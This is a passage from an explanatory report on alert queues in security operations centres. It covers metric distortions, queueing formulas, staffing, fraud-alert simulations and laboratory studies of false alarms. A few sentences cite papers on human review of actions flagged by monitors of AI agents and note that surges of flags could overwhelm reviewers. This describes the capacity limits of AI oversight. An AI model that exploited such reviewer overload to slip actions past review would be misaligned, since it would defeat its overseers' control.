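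Some alerts without a verdict are still waiting, while others have expired, meaning that the system deleted or closed them before anyone reviewed them. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and analysts reach a verdict on 700. Software closes 120 unseen because they have passed an age limit, and 180 are still waiting after eight hours. The uninvestigated rate is 30%, and the share that expired before review is 12%. If the software marks expired alerts as "closed", someone could mistake them for decisions and report an uninvestigated rate of 18%. A manager could bring that mistaken rate close to zero by lowering the age limit, even if analysts checked no more alerts.

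### Improving the average without helping

Closing trivial alerts quickly has a similar effect on average response times. Suppose that on the day of the ten incidents, analysts also opened 193 harmless alerts, after 30 minutes on average. The mean wait for all 200 opened alerts is then about 30 minutes. The team then adds a rule that closes 100 of the harmless alerts on arrival, and its software records a wait of zero for each. The mean falls to about 15 minutes. If the analysts spend the time saved on other work, the incidents wait exactly as long as before, and three of them still go unopened.

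Khalili's data show how large this effect can be in a working SOC, though for checking time and not for waits. Many checks lasted almost no time, because analysts closed the alert without expanding it to see the details. Khalili left these out of one analysis and kept them in another, which covered 33 weekday shifts from the same period:

| | Quick closures left out | Quick closures kept |
|---|---|---|
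| Investigations | 1,290 | 4,045 |
| Investigations that led to a new incident | 194 | 75 |
| Mean checking time, all investigations | 7 min 32 s | 1 min 53 s |
| Mean checking time, new incidents | 17 min 52 s | 18 min 13 s |

The overall mean in the second analysis is a quarter of that in the first, even though new incidents took slightly longer. A manager who saw only the overall means would think the SOC had become four times as fast.

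Percentiles for the whole queue can also hide delays to real incidents. Dropzone AI recommends averaging the time to a conclusion over all alerts, harmless and real, and supplements the mean with the median and the 95th percentile. In Khalili's second analysis, new incidents made up 1.9% of investigations, so every one of them could have taken longer than the 95th percentile, and only separate figures for real incidents would show it.

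### The figures to report

A report on response times should include at least the following:

- the period covered, the definition of an incident, and the number of separate incidents and of alerts;
- for real incidents, the median and 90th percentile of the time from alert to first opened, with unopened alerts included, and the share still unopened after one hour and after eight;
- the same figures for the time from alert to containment, with a statement of what counts as containment;
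- the median checking time for real and for false alerts, given separately;
- the uninvestigated rate at a fixed age, and the share of alerts that expired before review;
- the number of incidents that raised no alert, since they have no waiting time and appear in none of the other figures.

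## Calculating the delay that false alerts add to a queue

A team that records these figures knows how long its real incidents waited, but not how long they would have waited without the false alerts. A mathematical model of the queue can estimate the difference from how fast alerts arrive and how fast analysts check them, which most teams can measure. Agner Krarup Erlang developed the first models of this kind in the early 1900s to work out how much capacity the Danish telephone system needed. Call centres and emergency services now use such models to decide how many staff they need, according to *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, Green's chapter for hospital managers.

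### The simplest queue

Let λ be the average number of alerts that arrive in an hour and μ the average number that one analyst can check in an hour. Utilisation is λ ÷ μ. The simplest model assumes that:

- alerts arrive one at a time and independently of each other, at an average rate that does not change with the time of day;
- checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short, a few are very long, and the standard deviation equals the mean;
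- one analyst, who is always on duty, takes alerts in order of arrival and works at the same speed however long the queue is;
- every alert stays in the queue until the analyst reaches it;
- these conditions have lasted long enough for the average length of the queue to settle.

The exponential distribution has a convenient property. However long the analyst has already spent on an alert, the expected time left is still a full average check, 1/μ. If a new alert finds L alerts ahead of it on average, including the one under way, its mean total time T is therefore (L + 1) ÷ μ. A general result called Little's law says that L = λT. Putting the two together gives:

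T = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

This time runs from an alert's arrival to the analyst's verdict, as the TTA of Shah and colleagues does. At five minutes per check, μ is 12 an hour:

| Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before opening | Mean total time | Opened within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 min | 10 min | 99.9% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 min | 20 min | 96% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 min | 60 min | 66% |
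| 11.5 | 96% | 115 min | 120 min | 42% |

At 12 alerts an hour the formula has no answer, because the analyst never catches up and the queue keeps growing.

Suppose that one of the 11 alerts an hour in the third row is real. Without the ten false alerts, it would take 5.5 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent on checking. The false alerts add about 54.5 minutes, for a total of 60. Removing two of them cuts the total to 20 minutes, which eliminates nearly three quarters of the added delay.

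The last column of the table comes from the formula for the share of alerts still unopened after t hours, which is (λ ÷ μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t). A manager can use it to test whether a response target such as Capita's, 95% within an hour, is realistic. If the target is for opening alerts, one analyst who checks 12 an hour can meet it only while no more than about 9.2 an hour arrive, a utilisation of 77%. The analyst would then have nothing to check for nearly a quarter of the shift, which a manager might mistake for overstaffing.

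A busy queue also takes a long time to reach its long-run average wait. At 11 alerts an hour this takes roughly two days, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue will have shorter waits than those in the table.

### The cost of one more false alert

The slope of the formula shows how quickly the mean total time rises as alerts become more frequent:

marginal delay = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)²

At six alerts an hour, this slope is 1/36 of an hour, or 1.7 minutes, for each extra alert per hour. At 11 alerts an hour, it is one hour. The slope is accurate only for small changes, since one more alert an hour on top of 11 would use up all the analyst's time. A smaller change, one more false alert every ten hours, adds about 10 seconds to the mean at six alerts an hour and nearly seven minutes at 11.

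The cost of a single false alert can also be added up over all the alerts that it holds back. On average the total is λ ÷ (μ − λ)²:

| Alerts per hour | Marginal delay, per extra alert an hour | Total delay that one extra alert causes to others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 min | 10 min |
| 9 | 6.7 min | 1 hour |
| 11 | 60 min | 11 hours |
| 11.5 | 240 min | 46 hours |

In every row, the extra alert takes five minutes to check. At six alerts an hour, the analyst is idle half the time and soon absorbs the extra work, so only a few later alerts wait longer. At 11 alerts an hour, the analyst is idle only 8% of the time, so the extra work delays every alert that arrives before the queue next empties, which may be many hours later.

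Most of the delayed alerts are themselves false, so delaying them harms nobody. If 1% of alerts are real, each false alert in the busy team adds an average of 6.6 minutes (1% of 11 hours) to the total delay for real incidents. In the quiet team, it adds six seconds. A team therefore can't estimate the delay a false alert causes without knowing how busy its analysts are.

### Serving urgent alerts first

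Most SOCs do not take alerts strictly in order, because their software ranks alerts by severity. *Priority queues*, lecture notes by Virtamo, derives the mean waits when the analyst finishes the alert in hand and then takes the highest-ranked one waiting:

high-ranked wait = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

low-ranked wait = R ÷ [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the analyst's time spent on high-ranked and low-ranked alerts. R is the average time left on the current check when a new alert arrives, counted as zero if the analyst is idle.

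Suppose that one of the 11 alerts that arrive each hour is ranked high. The analyst is busy 11/12 of the time and, when busy, has an average of five minutes left on the current alert, so R is about 4.6 minutes. High-ranked alerts then wait 5 minutes on average, and the rest wait 60. The average over all 11 is still 55 minutes, as it was without priorities, because ranking adds no capacity. It can, however, move the delay onto alerts that don't matter.

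How much the ranking software helps real incidents depends on how many of them it ranks correctly. Incidents ranked high wait about 5 minutes on average, and those ranked low wait about an hour. If a third of real incidents rank low, their overall average wait is two thirds of 5 minutes plus one third of 60, or about 23 minutes, which is far from the average for either group. If the software ranked alerts at random, 10 of every 11 incidents would rank low and the overall average would be back at 55 minutes.

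Ranking more alerts high is one way to catch real incidents that were wrongly ranked low. If six of the 11 alerts rank high, they wait about 9 minutes and the other five wait 110. If the wider high-ranked category included 95% of real incidents, the average wait across all real incidents would fall to about 14 minutes, but the few still ranked low would wait nearly twice as long as before. If ten of the 11 rank high, the high-ranked wait rises to 27.5 minutes and the label becomes much less useful.

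An analyst could also pause a low-ranked check as soon as a high-ranked alert arrives. As Green points out, hospitals do this for stroke patients but not usually for others. In the example, pausing would cut the wait for high-ranked alerts from 5 minutes to about 30 seconds and add only about 30 seconds to each low-ranked alert. These figures are optimistic because they leave out any time the analyst loses in resuming a half-finished check.

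### Surges and backlogs

The formulas so far work only when the arrival rate is below the checking rate. When a newly released detection rule misfires, or an attacker scans the whole network, alerts may arrive for hours faster than anyone can check them. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) recommends a simpler calculation for such periods, which ignores random variation and treats alerts like water flowing into and out of a tank.

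Suppose an analyst who can check 12 alerts an hour normally receives 9, but receives 20 an hour for three hours. The backlog grows by 8 an hour and reaches 24. When arrivals fall back to 9, the analyst gains only 3 an hour on the backlog, so it takes eight more hours to clear:

| Hours since the surge began | Backlog | Wait for an alert that arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 40 min |
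| 3 | 24 | 2 hours |
| 7 | 12 | 1 hour |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

An alert's wait is the backlog divided by the checking rate. The surge delays 132 alerts by an hour on average, and 72 of them arrive after the surge ends. An incident seven hours after the surge began would still wait an hour, even though the alerts arriving around that time would look normal on their own. The day's average can also hide the problem, because over 24 hours the analyst receives about 10.4 alerts an hour, which is within capacity.

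The recovery time depends on how much spare time the analyst normally has. With 6 alerts an hour instead of 9, the same backlog would clear in four hours. With 11 an hour, it would take a full day, and another surge might well arrive before then.

For a small team, the backlog of 24 is only a rough forecast. To estimate the effect of chance, Green and colleagues set the backlog's variance equal to expected arrivals plus expected checks. Here that is 60 plus 36, so about 95% of such surges would leave between 5 and 43 alerts waiting. The calculation is more precise for a large operation. In their example, a call centre with 180 staff gets more calls than it can handle from 7:30am to 2:30pm, and they could predict that the queue would clear between 4:30pm and 5:30pm.

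Dividing the backlog by the checking rate can also help test whether a queue explains the delay in the Capita case. At 12 alerts an hour, an alert would wait 58 hours only if nearly 700 others were ahead of it. At 15 minutes per alert, it would take about 230. Capita's records could show whether there was a backlog of that size. If there wasn't, the queue can't explain the delay. Green similarly notes that hospital models predict only the time people wait because no staff are free.

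*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers a newer setting, where software monitors AI agents and people review what it flags. The paper argues that a surge of correct flags could overwhelm reviewers, because review teams are small and cannot grow quickly during an incident. It offers no measurements, but the same calculation would apply.

### Matching staff to the arrival pattern

Alert volumes often rise and fall at predictable times of day. A team with the same number of analysts at all hours may then be overloaded every afternoon and idle every night, even if it has enough analyst hours in total.

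Suppose 32 alerts an hour arrive during the 12 daytime hours and 8 an hour at night. Two analysts on duty around the clock can together check 24 an hour. By evening 96 alerts are waiting, a new alert waits four hours, and the analysts need half the night to clear the backlog. Three analysts by day and one at night work the same 48 analyst-hours a day, but the average wait is about 12 minutes by day and 10 at night.

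*Using Queuing Theory to Reduce Wait, Stay in Emergency Department* (Chowdhury, Riddles and MacKenzie, 2018) reports that Lehigh Valley Health Network in the United States used a queueing model to match emergency staff to patient arrivals without adding hours. The number of patients who walked out fell by 58%, and stays became up to 20% shorter. The model was part of a wider improvement programme, so the new rota may not have caused all of the change.

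A long wait is most harmful when there is a deadline. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, applies a queueing formula to actions that the software refers to a human operator. It treats the review as too slow if the average wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. This test is sensible but lenient, because many individual waits will be longer than the average.

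Alerts on instant payments have a particularly strict deadline. Brazil's Pix system settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, each within seconds, and a bank can't reverse them afterwards. The bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system and releases a held transfer automatically if its alert expires before an analyst decides.

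In the simulation, software scores each transfer for fraud risk. A fixed rule blocks the highest-scoring transfers and holds the next highest for review. With a constant number of analysts through the day, 52% of the held transfers expired. Scheduling the same analyst hours to match the pattern of arrivals reduced this to 2%. The team had enough hours in both cases, with a utilisation of about 80%.

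They then reduced the team from six analysts to three without changing the software that scored transfers. They compared the fixed rule with a queue-aware rule, which holds fewer transfers as the queue grows. The table gives the averages from ten simulated runs at each team size, with staff matched to arrivals. The utilisation figures for the smaller teams follow from the 80% for six:

| Analysts | Utilisation under the fixed rule | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule |
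|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 96% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 120% | 59% | 3% |
| 3 | 160% | 77% | 12% |

At 160% utilisation, a team has time to check 62.5% of its alerts, so only 37.5% should expire. In the simulation, twice that share expired. One likely reason is that analysts took the oldest transfer first, which in an overloaded queue is the one closest to its deadline. An analyst who starts a check with two minutes left will usually finish too late. If so, an overloaded team with fixed deadlines might do better to take newer alerts first, but the researchers did not test this.

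The number of expired alerts is a poor measure of success on its own. With six analysts, fewer alerts expired under the queue-aware rule than under the fixed rule, but fraudsters got away with 22% of the money they tried to take, compared with 12% under the fixed rule. The queue-aware rule held fewer suspicious transfers and blocked none outright. With three analysts, the losses were almost equal, at 31% and 32%. With four, the first results suggested that the queue-aware rule might be better, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

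These results depend on assumptions, because Zeimarani and colleagues had no public data on how long analysts' checks take or how accurate they are. They assumed that the median check takes six minutes, and that analysts would stop 85% of hijacked-account payments but only 55% of those in which a fraudster had tricked the customer into paying. If real checks take twice as long, a team of six would be as overloaded as the simulated team of three. The simulation is good evidence that the timing of shifts can matter as much as the number of analysts, but the 52% and 2% are not forecasts for any bank.

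### Where the formulas fail

Real checking times may vary more than the exponential distribution allows. A more general formula for one analyst, named after Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine, takes this into account:

mean wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × mean checking time

Here ρ is utilisation and c is the standard deviation of checking times divided by their mean. For the exponential distribution c is 1, and the middle term disappears. At 11 alerts an hour, the formula gives very different waits for similar means:

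| Checking times | Mean check | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 minutes | 5 min | 27.5 min |
| Exponential | 5 min | 55 min |
| Nine in ten take 2 minutes, one in ten takes 32 | 5 min | 117 min |
| Nine in ten take 1 minute, one in ten takes 36 | 4.5 min | 68 min |

A team that went from the first row to the last would cut its average checking time by 10% but more than double its average wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, warn that AI assistants could have this effect if they speed up most tasks but make occasional errors that take a long time to fix. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not measure the effect in a workplace. But SOCs have the conditions for it, since new incidents in Khalili's data took about ten times as long to check as the average alert. A team should therefore record the spread of its checking times as well as the mean.

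When several analysts share one queue, alerts wait much less time than the single-analyst formula predicts. At the same utilisation of 92%, the mean wait is 55 minutes for one analyst, 26 for two and about 4 for ten. If one analyst in a large team is stuck on a difficult alert, the others can still handle the rest of the queue. A SOC with one analyst per shift, as Capita had, does not have this protection. A larger team does not help in a prolonged overload, however. If ten analysts receive ten times the surge in the earlier example, their backlog is ten times as large and the longest wait is still about two hours.

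Related alerts break the assumption of independent arrivals. A single scan or intruder can set off hundreds of alerts within minutes. Green suggests testing the assumption by counting arrivals in fixed intervals of, say, 30 minutes. If arrivals are independent and their average rate is steady, the variance of the counts will be close to their mean. A much larger variance means that alerts come in bursts and that waits will be longer than the formula's estimate. A common approximation replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with the square of the same measure of variability for the gaps between arrivals. If that square is 5, the wait at 11 alerts an hour rises from 55 minutes to 165.

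Even this approximation may be wrong for a SOC, because it assumes that each gap between alerts is independent of the last. It also assumes that an analyst checks each alert separately, but an analyst who recognises a scan may close all its alerts together. In that case, the team should treat each group as one arrival and measure the time spent on the whole group.

Simulation is usually the better method when several of these problems occur together. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, in *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis*, simulated a SOC to study how many analysts it needed, with what mix of expertise and at what cost. A team with good records can run a simulation using its own arrival and checking times, then run it again without the false alerts. Before the second run, the team should check that the simulation reproduces the waits it recorded.

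The calculation can also mislead when analysts change their pace. If an analyst with 11 alerts an hour hurries and spends four minutes on each instead of five, the mean total time falls from 60 minutes to 15, but the checks may be worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion leaves examiners with less time per application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Bartolucci and Vivo show that skipping more checks can even be the rational response to a long queue, since each minute spent on one item delays all the others. An analyst may also slow down when an overload goes on for hours, which would make the queue even longer. These formulas can't predict whether an analyst will speed up or slow down, because they take the checking rate as given, and they contain no term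 for mistakes.

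## Laboratory tests of whether false alerts slow people down

Laboratory experiments can show whether false alerts change how fast people work, because the researchers control how many alerts are false and time the responses. Some experiments measure how long people who are busy with another task take to turn to an alert. Others measure how long people take to check an alert once they have started.

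### Slow responses and ignored alerts

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, studied how quickly people responded to a detector's warnings while working on a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. When the detector's precision (the share of warnings that were true) was high, people responded quickly. At middling to low precision, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, and at low precision most were slow. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest level in the experiment.

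Getty and colleagues judged these strategies to be nearly optimal under the experiment's payment system. Participants who briefly delayed responding to a doubtful warning to protect their tracking score were acting reasonably. Slow responses can therefore come from incentives as well as from tiredness or carelessness, and a manager who wants faster responses may have to reduce what staff lose by interrupting their other work.

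In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alerts at roughly the rate that the alerts were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alerts or none. The urgency of the alert and the difficulty of the main task also made a modest difference, according to *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment.

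Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. If 75% of alerts are true, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, matching leaves three quarters of real incidents without a response.

### When people can check an alert

A SOC analyst can usually check further evidence before deciding, and this changes behaviour a great deal. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic to order supplies while a detector flagged faulty containers with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

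In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check an alert. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. By the second half, students whose alerts were 10% precise acted on only about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alerts were at most 50% precise, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alerts. Under this scoring, ignoring every alert at 10% precision is right 90% of the time, but it misses every faulty container that the detector catches.

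In the second experiment, 80 students could look up the container's true condition, which took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. Ignoring alerts almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alerts were true, most students checked nearly every alert, and they made the right decision about 98% of the time. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alerts. The fourth added another task, and the extra workload did affect how people responded.

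These results are the best evidence against the idea that people inevitably start ignoring a detector that is usually wrong. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found similar evidence in an earlier experiment, in which people who knew that a detector was unreliable investigated its alerts more often.

But checking every alert leaves less time for other work. Where precision was 50% or less, students who could check alerts completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 for those who couldn't. In a SOC, much of an analyst's other work is more alerts, so carefully checking false ones would lengthen the queue. Checking was also unusually easy in the experiments because the extra information always showed whether an alert was true, whereas a security analyst may spend 20 minutes on an alert and still be unsure.

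### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Missed incidents matter too, because a detector that rarely raises false alerts may miss more of them. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) proposed distinguishing between compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which is trusting that nothing is wrong while the detector is silent. In principle, false alerts reduce compliance and missed incidents reduce reliance. An analyst with low compliance leaves alerts unopened, while one with low reliance spends time searching the logs for attacks the detector might have missed.

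Compliance can be hard to lose entirely. Students in Meyer's experiment adjusted partly to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Reliance may be easier to lose. In the second chemical plant experiment, silences were correct 98% of the time for one group and 93% for another, and students in the second group checked silent cases much more often. But Manzey and colleagues cite several studies in which false alerts seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance, so the two may not be fully independent.

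Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found grounds for accepting more false alerts in exchange for fewer misses. Student pilots kept a simulated aircraft steady while a display warned of possible collisions. Twelve pilots used a detector that made equal numbers of false alerts and misses, and another 12 used one that made four times as many false alerts as misses. With simple on-off alerts, the numbers for each run of 80 passing aircraft were:

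| | Equal errors | More false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 36 | 42 |
| False alerts | 10 | 16 |
| Missed conflicts | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 78% | 72% |

Response times averaged about nine seconds in both groups and did not differ significantly overall. When the steering task was easy, pilots with more false alerts were up to about a second slower. But they were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, and their steering error was about 11% lower. They probably steered better partly because they trusted the detector to alert them to any conflict and spent less time watching the traffic display.

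This is a fair argument against judging a detector by its false alerts alone, but it doesn't extend to a detector that is nearly always wrong. The second group had more false alerts, but precision was only six percentage points lower. Wickens and Colcombe advised caution in applying the result where incidents are very rare. They also couldn't fully explain the large gain in detection. Some of the gain may come from differences between the groups, because they were different pilots in two separate experiments.

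In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) looked more closely at the effects of missed faults, using a flight simulation with 65 students and a detector that made no false alerts. Every group with a detector monitored better than a group without one. But students whose detector caught only about 69% of faults had to put more effort into watching the instruments and did worse on another task.

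In a 2007 review of 22 studies, described in the same paper, Wickens and Dixon found that people did worse with automated help than without it once its reliability fell below about 70%. Researchers in this field often define reliability as the share of all events that the detector classifies correctly, so this figure is not a minimum for precision. By that definition, the detector in the opening example is 99.9% reliable, although 99.1% of its alerts are false.

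### Security alerts that were 50% or 86% false

The experiment closest to a SOC analyst's work is Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate "impossible travel" alerts, which flag a user who logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. In one true alert, a user logged in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours.

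Many such alerts have an innocent explanation. The user may be on a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country, or may be abroad with a phone that still connects through its home country. Volunteers had a written playbook with typical travel times and advice on spotting these cases. They did not know how many alerts were false and got no feedback on their decisions in the main task.

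Everyone judged 50 alerts, plus two that tested whether they were paying attention. One group had 25 true and 25 false alerts, and the other had seven true and 43 false. After excluding one person who failed an attention test, Layman and Roden analysed 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second:

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per alert | 15.6 s | 21.4 s |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |
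| Median precision of escalations | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Mean share of decisions correct | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Precision here is the share of a person's escalations that were true. The groups showed statistically significant differences in time and precision, but not in sensitivity. They reported similar workload and equal confidence in their decisions. Layman and Roden concluded that a detector with only 50% false alerts "would yield significant improvements in analyst accuracy".

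### How much of the fall in precision is arithmetic

The precision results do not support that conclusion. When more of the alerts are false, a person's precision falls even if their error rates stay the same, just as a detector's precision falls when incidents are rarer.

On average, the 50% group escalated 78% of its 25 true alerts, or 19.5. Because 80% of its escalations were true, it must also have escalated about 4.9 of its 25 false alerts, or 19.5%. At the same rates, a group with seven true and 43 false alerts would have made 5.5 true escalations and 8.4 false ones, a precision of 39%. Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% would therefore have happened even if the two groups had been equally skilled.

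Averages of ratios don't combine exactly, so we repeated the calculation from another starting point. If the 50% group got 75% of all decisions right and caught 78% of true alerts, it wrongly escalated about 28% of false ones. Its predicted precision if 86% of its alerts had been false is then 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 that the 86% group achieved. By the same method, the 86% group wrongly escalated about 23% of its false alerts. It sent more false alerts to senior analysts, about ten per person compared with seven, but only because it had more of them to judge. The two groups also made similar shares of correct decisions, 0.75 and 0.76, so there is no sign there that either was more accurate.

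The difference in sensitivity was not significant, but the experiment can't rule out a serious loss. Each person in the 86% group had only seven true alerts, so one mistake changed their sensitivity by 14 percentage points. Mean sensitivity was nine points lower in that group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points higher to 21 points lower.

### Whether the volunteers really slowed down

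The difference in time could also come from the mix of alerts. If everyone in both groups spent 7.5 seconds on each true alert and about 24 seconds on each false one, the averages would match those Layman and Roden observed without anyone having slowed down.

It is plausible that false alerts took longer in this task. Two ordinary connections from distant cities are suspicious at a glance, while dismissing an alert means finding the innocent explanation. But a threefold difference is large. With a smaller one, the mix would explain only part of the gap:

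| Time on a false alert compared with a true one | Predicted mean for the 86% group | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 15.6 s | 5.8 s |
| 1.5 times as long | 17.8 s | 3.6 s |
| Twice as long | 19.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Three times as long | 21.2 s | 0.2 s |

Layman and Roden do not give separate times for true and false alerts, and they acknowledge that someone needs to compare them. This should be possible without a new experiment, because they published their data and the software records when each participant viewed and classified each alert, according to its description in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020). The comparison would still be imperfect because the groups judged different selections of alerts, so it would be safest to compare times only on alerts that appeared in both selections.

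The answer matters for staffing. If false alerts merely take longer to check, removing them saves only the time spent on them. If they also slow analysts down on everything else, removing them would speed up the checks on real incidents too. Suppose a lone analyst who receives eight alerts an hour takes 37% longer over each check, the same proportion as the gap between the groups. A five-minute check then takes nearly seven minutes, and by the simplest queueing formula the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its check rises from 15 minutes to about 80.

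Layman and Roden suggest two reasons for a real slowdown. People may take more care with a detector they have learnt to distrust, or they may see too few true alerts to learn what one looks like. Neither is quite the same as fatigue. Volunteers got faster as the session went on, perhaps because they were learning the task or losing interest. The session lasted under an hour, so it can't show what happens after a full shift or months of work.

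The size of the effect also can't be applied directly to a working SOC. In Khalili's records, new incidents took much longer to check than other alerts, so a queue with more false alerts would have had a lower average checking time even if each check had become slower.

### Rare attacks

Even in the 86% group, one alert in seven was true, compared with about one in 7,100 at the supercomputing centre after automatic blocking. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested rarer attacks by varying the share of malicious emails among ordinary ones. Layman and Roden describe the result as a logarithmic fall in people's ability to detect malicious emails as those emails became rarer. On such a curve, each halving of the share lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

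They add that the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. That would reconcile it with their own result, since sensitivity might fall only when the share of harmless emails is higher than 86%. It is also a reason not to extend the curve to one in 7,100, which is far beyond the range where anyone has shown that it holds.

In an experiment, Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained people on security alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then gave everyone a set with 32%. Those who had trained with more threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. Both groups had the same final mix, so the share of real threats in it can't explain the difference. The result suggests that people learn to recognise attacks partly by seeing enough of them, and that they learn poorly from a queue with very few true alerts.

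Not every experiment has found an effect. In *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability* (Cooke, 2019), 172 psychology students looked for attacks in simulated network traffic with a detector that was 60%, 80% or 95% reliable. The groups did not differ measurably in performance or situation awareness. But a new event appeared every two or three seconds, and students could respond to each one only until the next appeared. They had no opportunity to slow down, so the experiment provides little evidence about delay.

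No replication of Layman and Roden's experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 112 professional airport screeners examined X-ray images of bags in sessions of about 90 minutes, using a detector that marked possible explosives. Screeners missed more knives when the detector marked a different part of the bag from the knife.

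This shows that a false alert can draw attention away from a real threat nearby. The study doesn't test whether more false alerts slow people down, because every group had 48 true and 32 false alerts. It also shows that researchers can test large numbers of professionals during paid working hours, using realistic material.

### A better experiment

A more useful test would have working analysts complete several full shifts in a simulated SOC, with far fewer true alerts than in any security experiment so far. It would also vary alert volume and precision separately, because the two often change together but can have different effects. For example, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) report that 313 of 315 collision warnings in a West African air traffic system were false, but the warnings came only about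 once a day over 11 months. Controllers there may distrust the warnings without ever having a queue of them.

Volume may also matter without any distrust. Stanton and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, mention a 1972 study by Duncan in which a skilled operator faced with seven simultaneous alarms never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. To separate volume from precision, an experiment in a simulated SOC might have four groups:

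| | One in 80 alerts true | One in 20 alerts true |
|---|---|---|
| 80 alerts per shift | 1 true alert per shift | 4 true alerts per shift |
| 20 alerts per shift | 1 true alert every four shifts | 1 true alert per shift |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of volume, and comparing the columns would show the effect of precision. A SOC that removes 60 false alerts from a shift with 80 alerts moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right. This changes volume and precision together, so the SOC can't tell from its own records which one mattered.

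Rare incidents produce little data. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, a study needs about 250 true alerts in each group. In the bottom-left group, one analyst would need 1,000 shifts to see that many. A study could instead follow the approach of Dutt and colleagues and have every analyst judge the same final set of 20 alerts, four of them true, after several shifts with different queues. About 63 analysts per group would then be enough, although some might notice the sudden run of attacks and become more careful.

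A slowdown would be easier to detect. If professionals' times varied as much as those of Layman and Roden's volunteers, about 13 professionals per group could be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the two volunteer groups. The software should record when each alert arrives, when the analyst opens it and when the analyst decides, with separate results for true and false alerts. The experiment should also give analysts other work that falls behind when they stop to check an alert, and include some alerts that remain inconclusive after checking, because these are two of the main reasons why someone in a real SOC might put off opening an alert.

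## Testing the effect in a working hospital or security team

Even a realistic simulation can't show how staff behave after months of alerts about real patients or real networks. Hospitals have made the most progress in measuring this, because a camera can record when a nurse reaches a patient whose monitor has sounded an alert, which hospital staff call an alarm.

### Filming nurses in a children's hospital

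For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours. Half of the sessions took place in intensive care, with children whose heart or lungs were failing, and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras covered the monitor, the patient, and every door and window through which staff could look in. The researchers measured response time from the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in from outside.

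Of the 5,070 alarms that occurred during filming, the researchers kept 647 for the main analysis. These met three conditions: the alarm was of a type that can signal a threat to life, no clinician was in the room, and filming had been under way for at least two hours. The third condition let the researchers measure exposure by counting the same patient's nonactionable alarms in the preceding 120 minutes.

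| Nonactionable alarms in past 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Observed median | Observed 90th percentile | Modelled response time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
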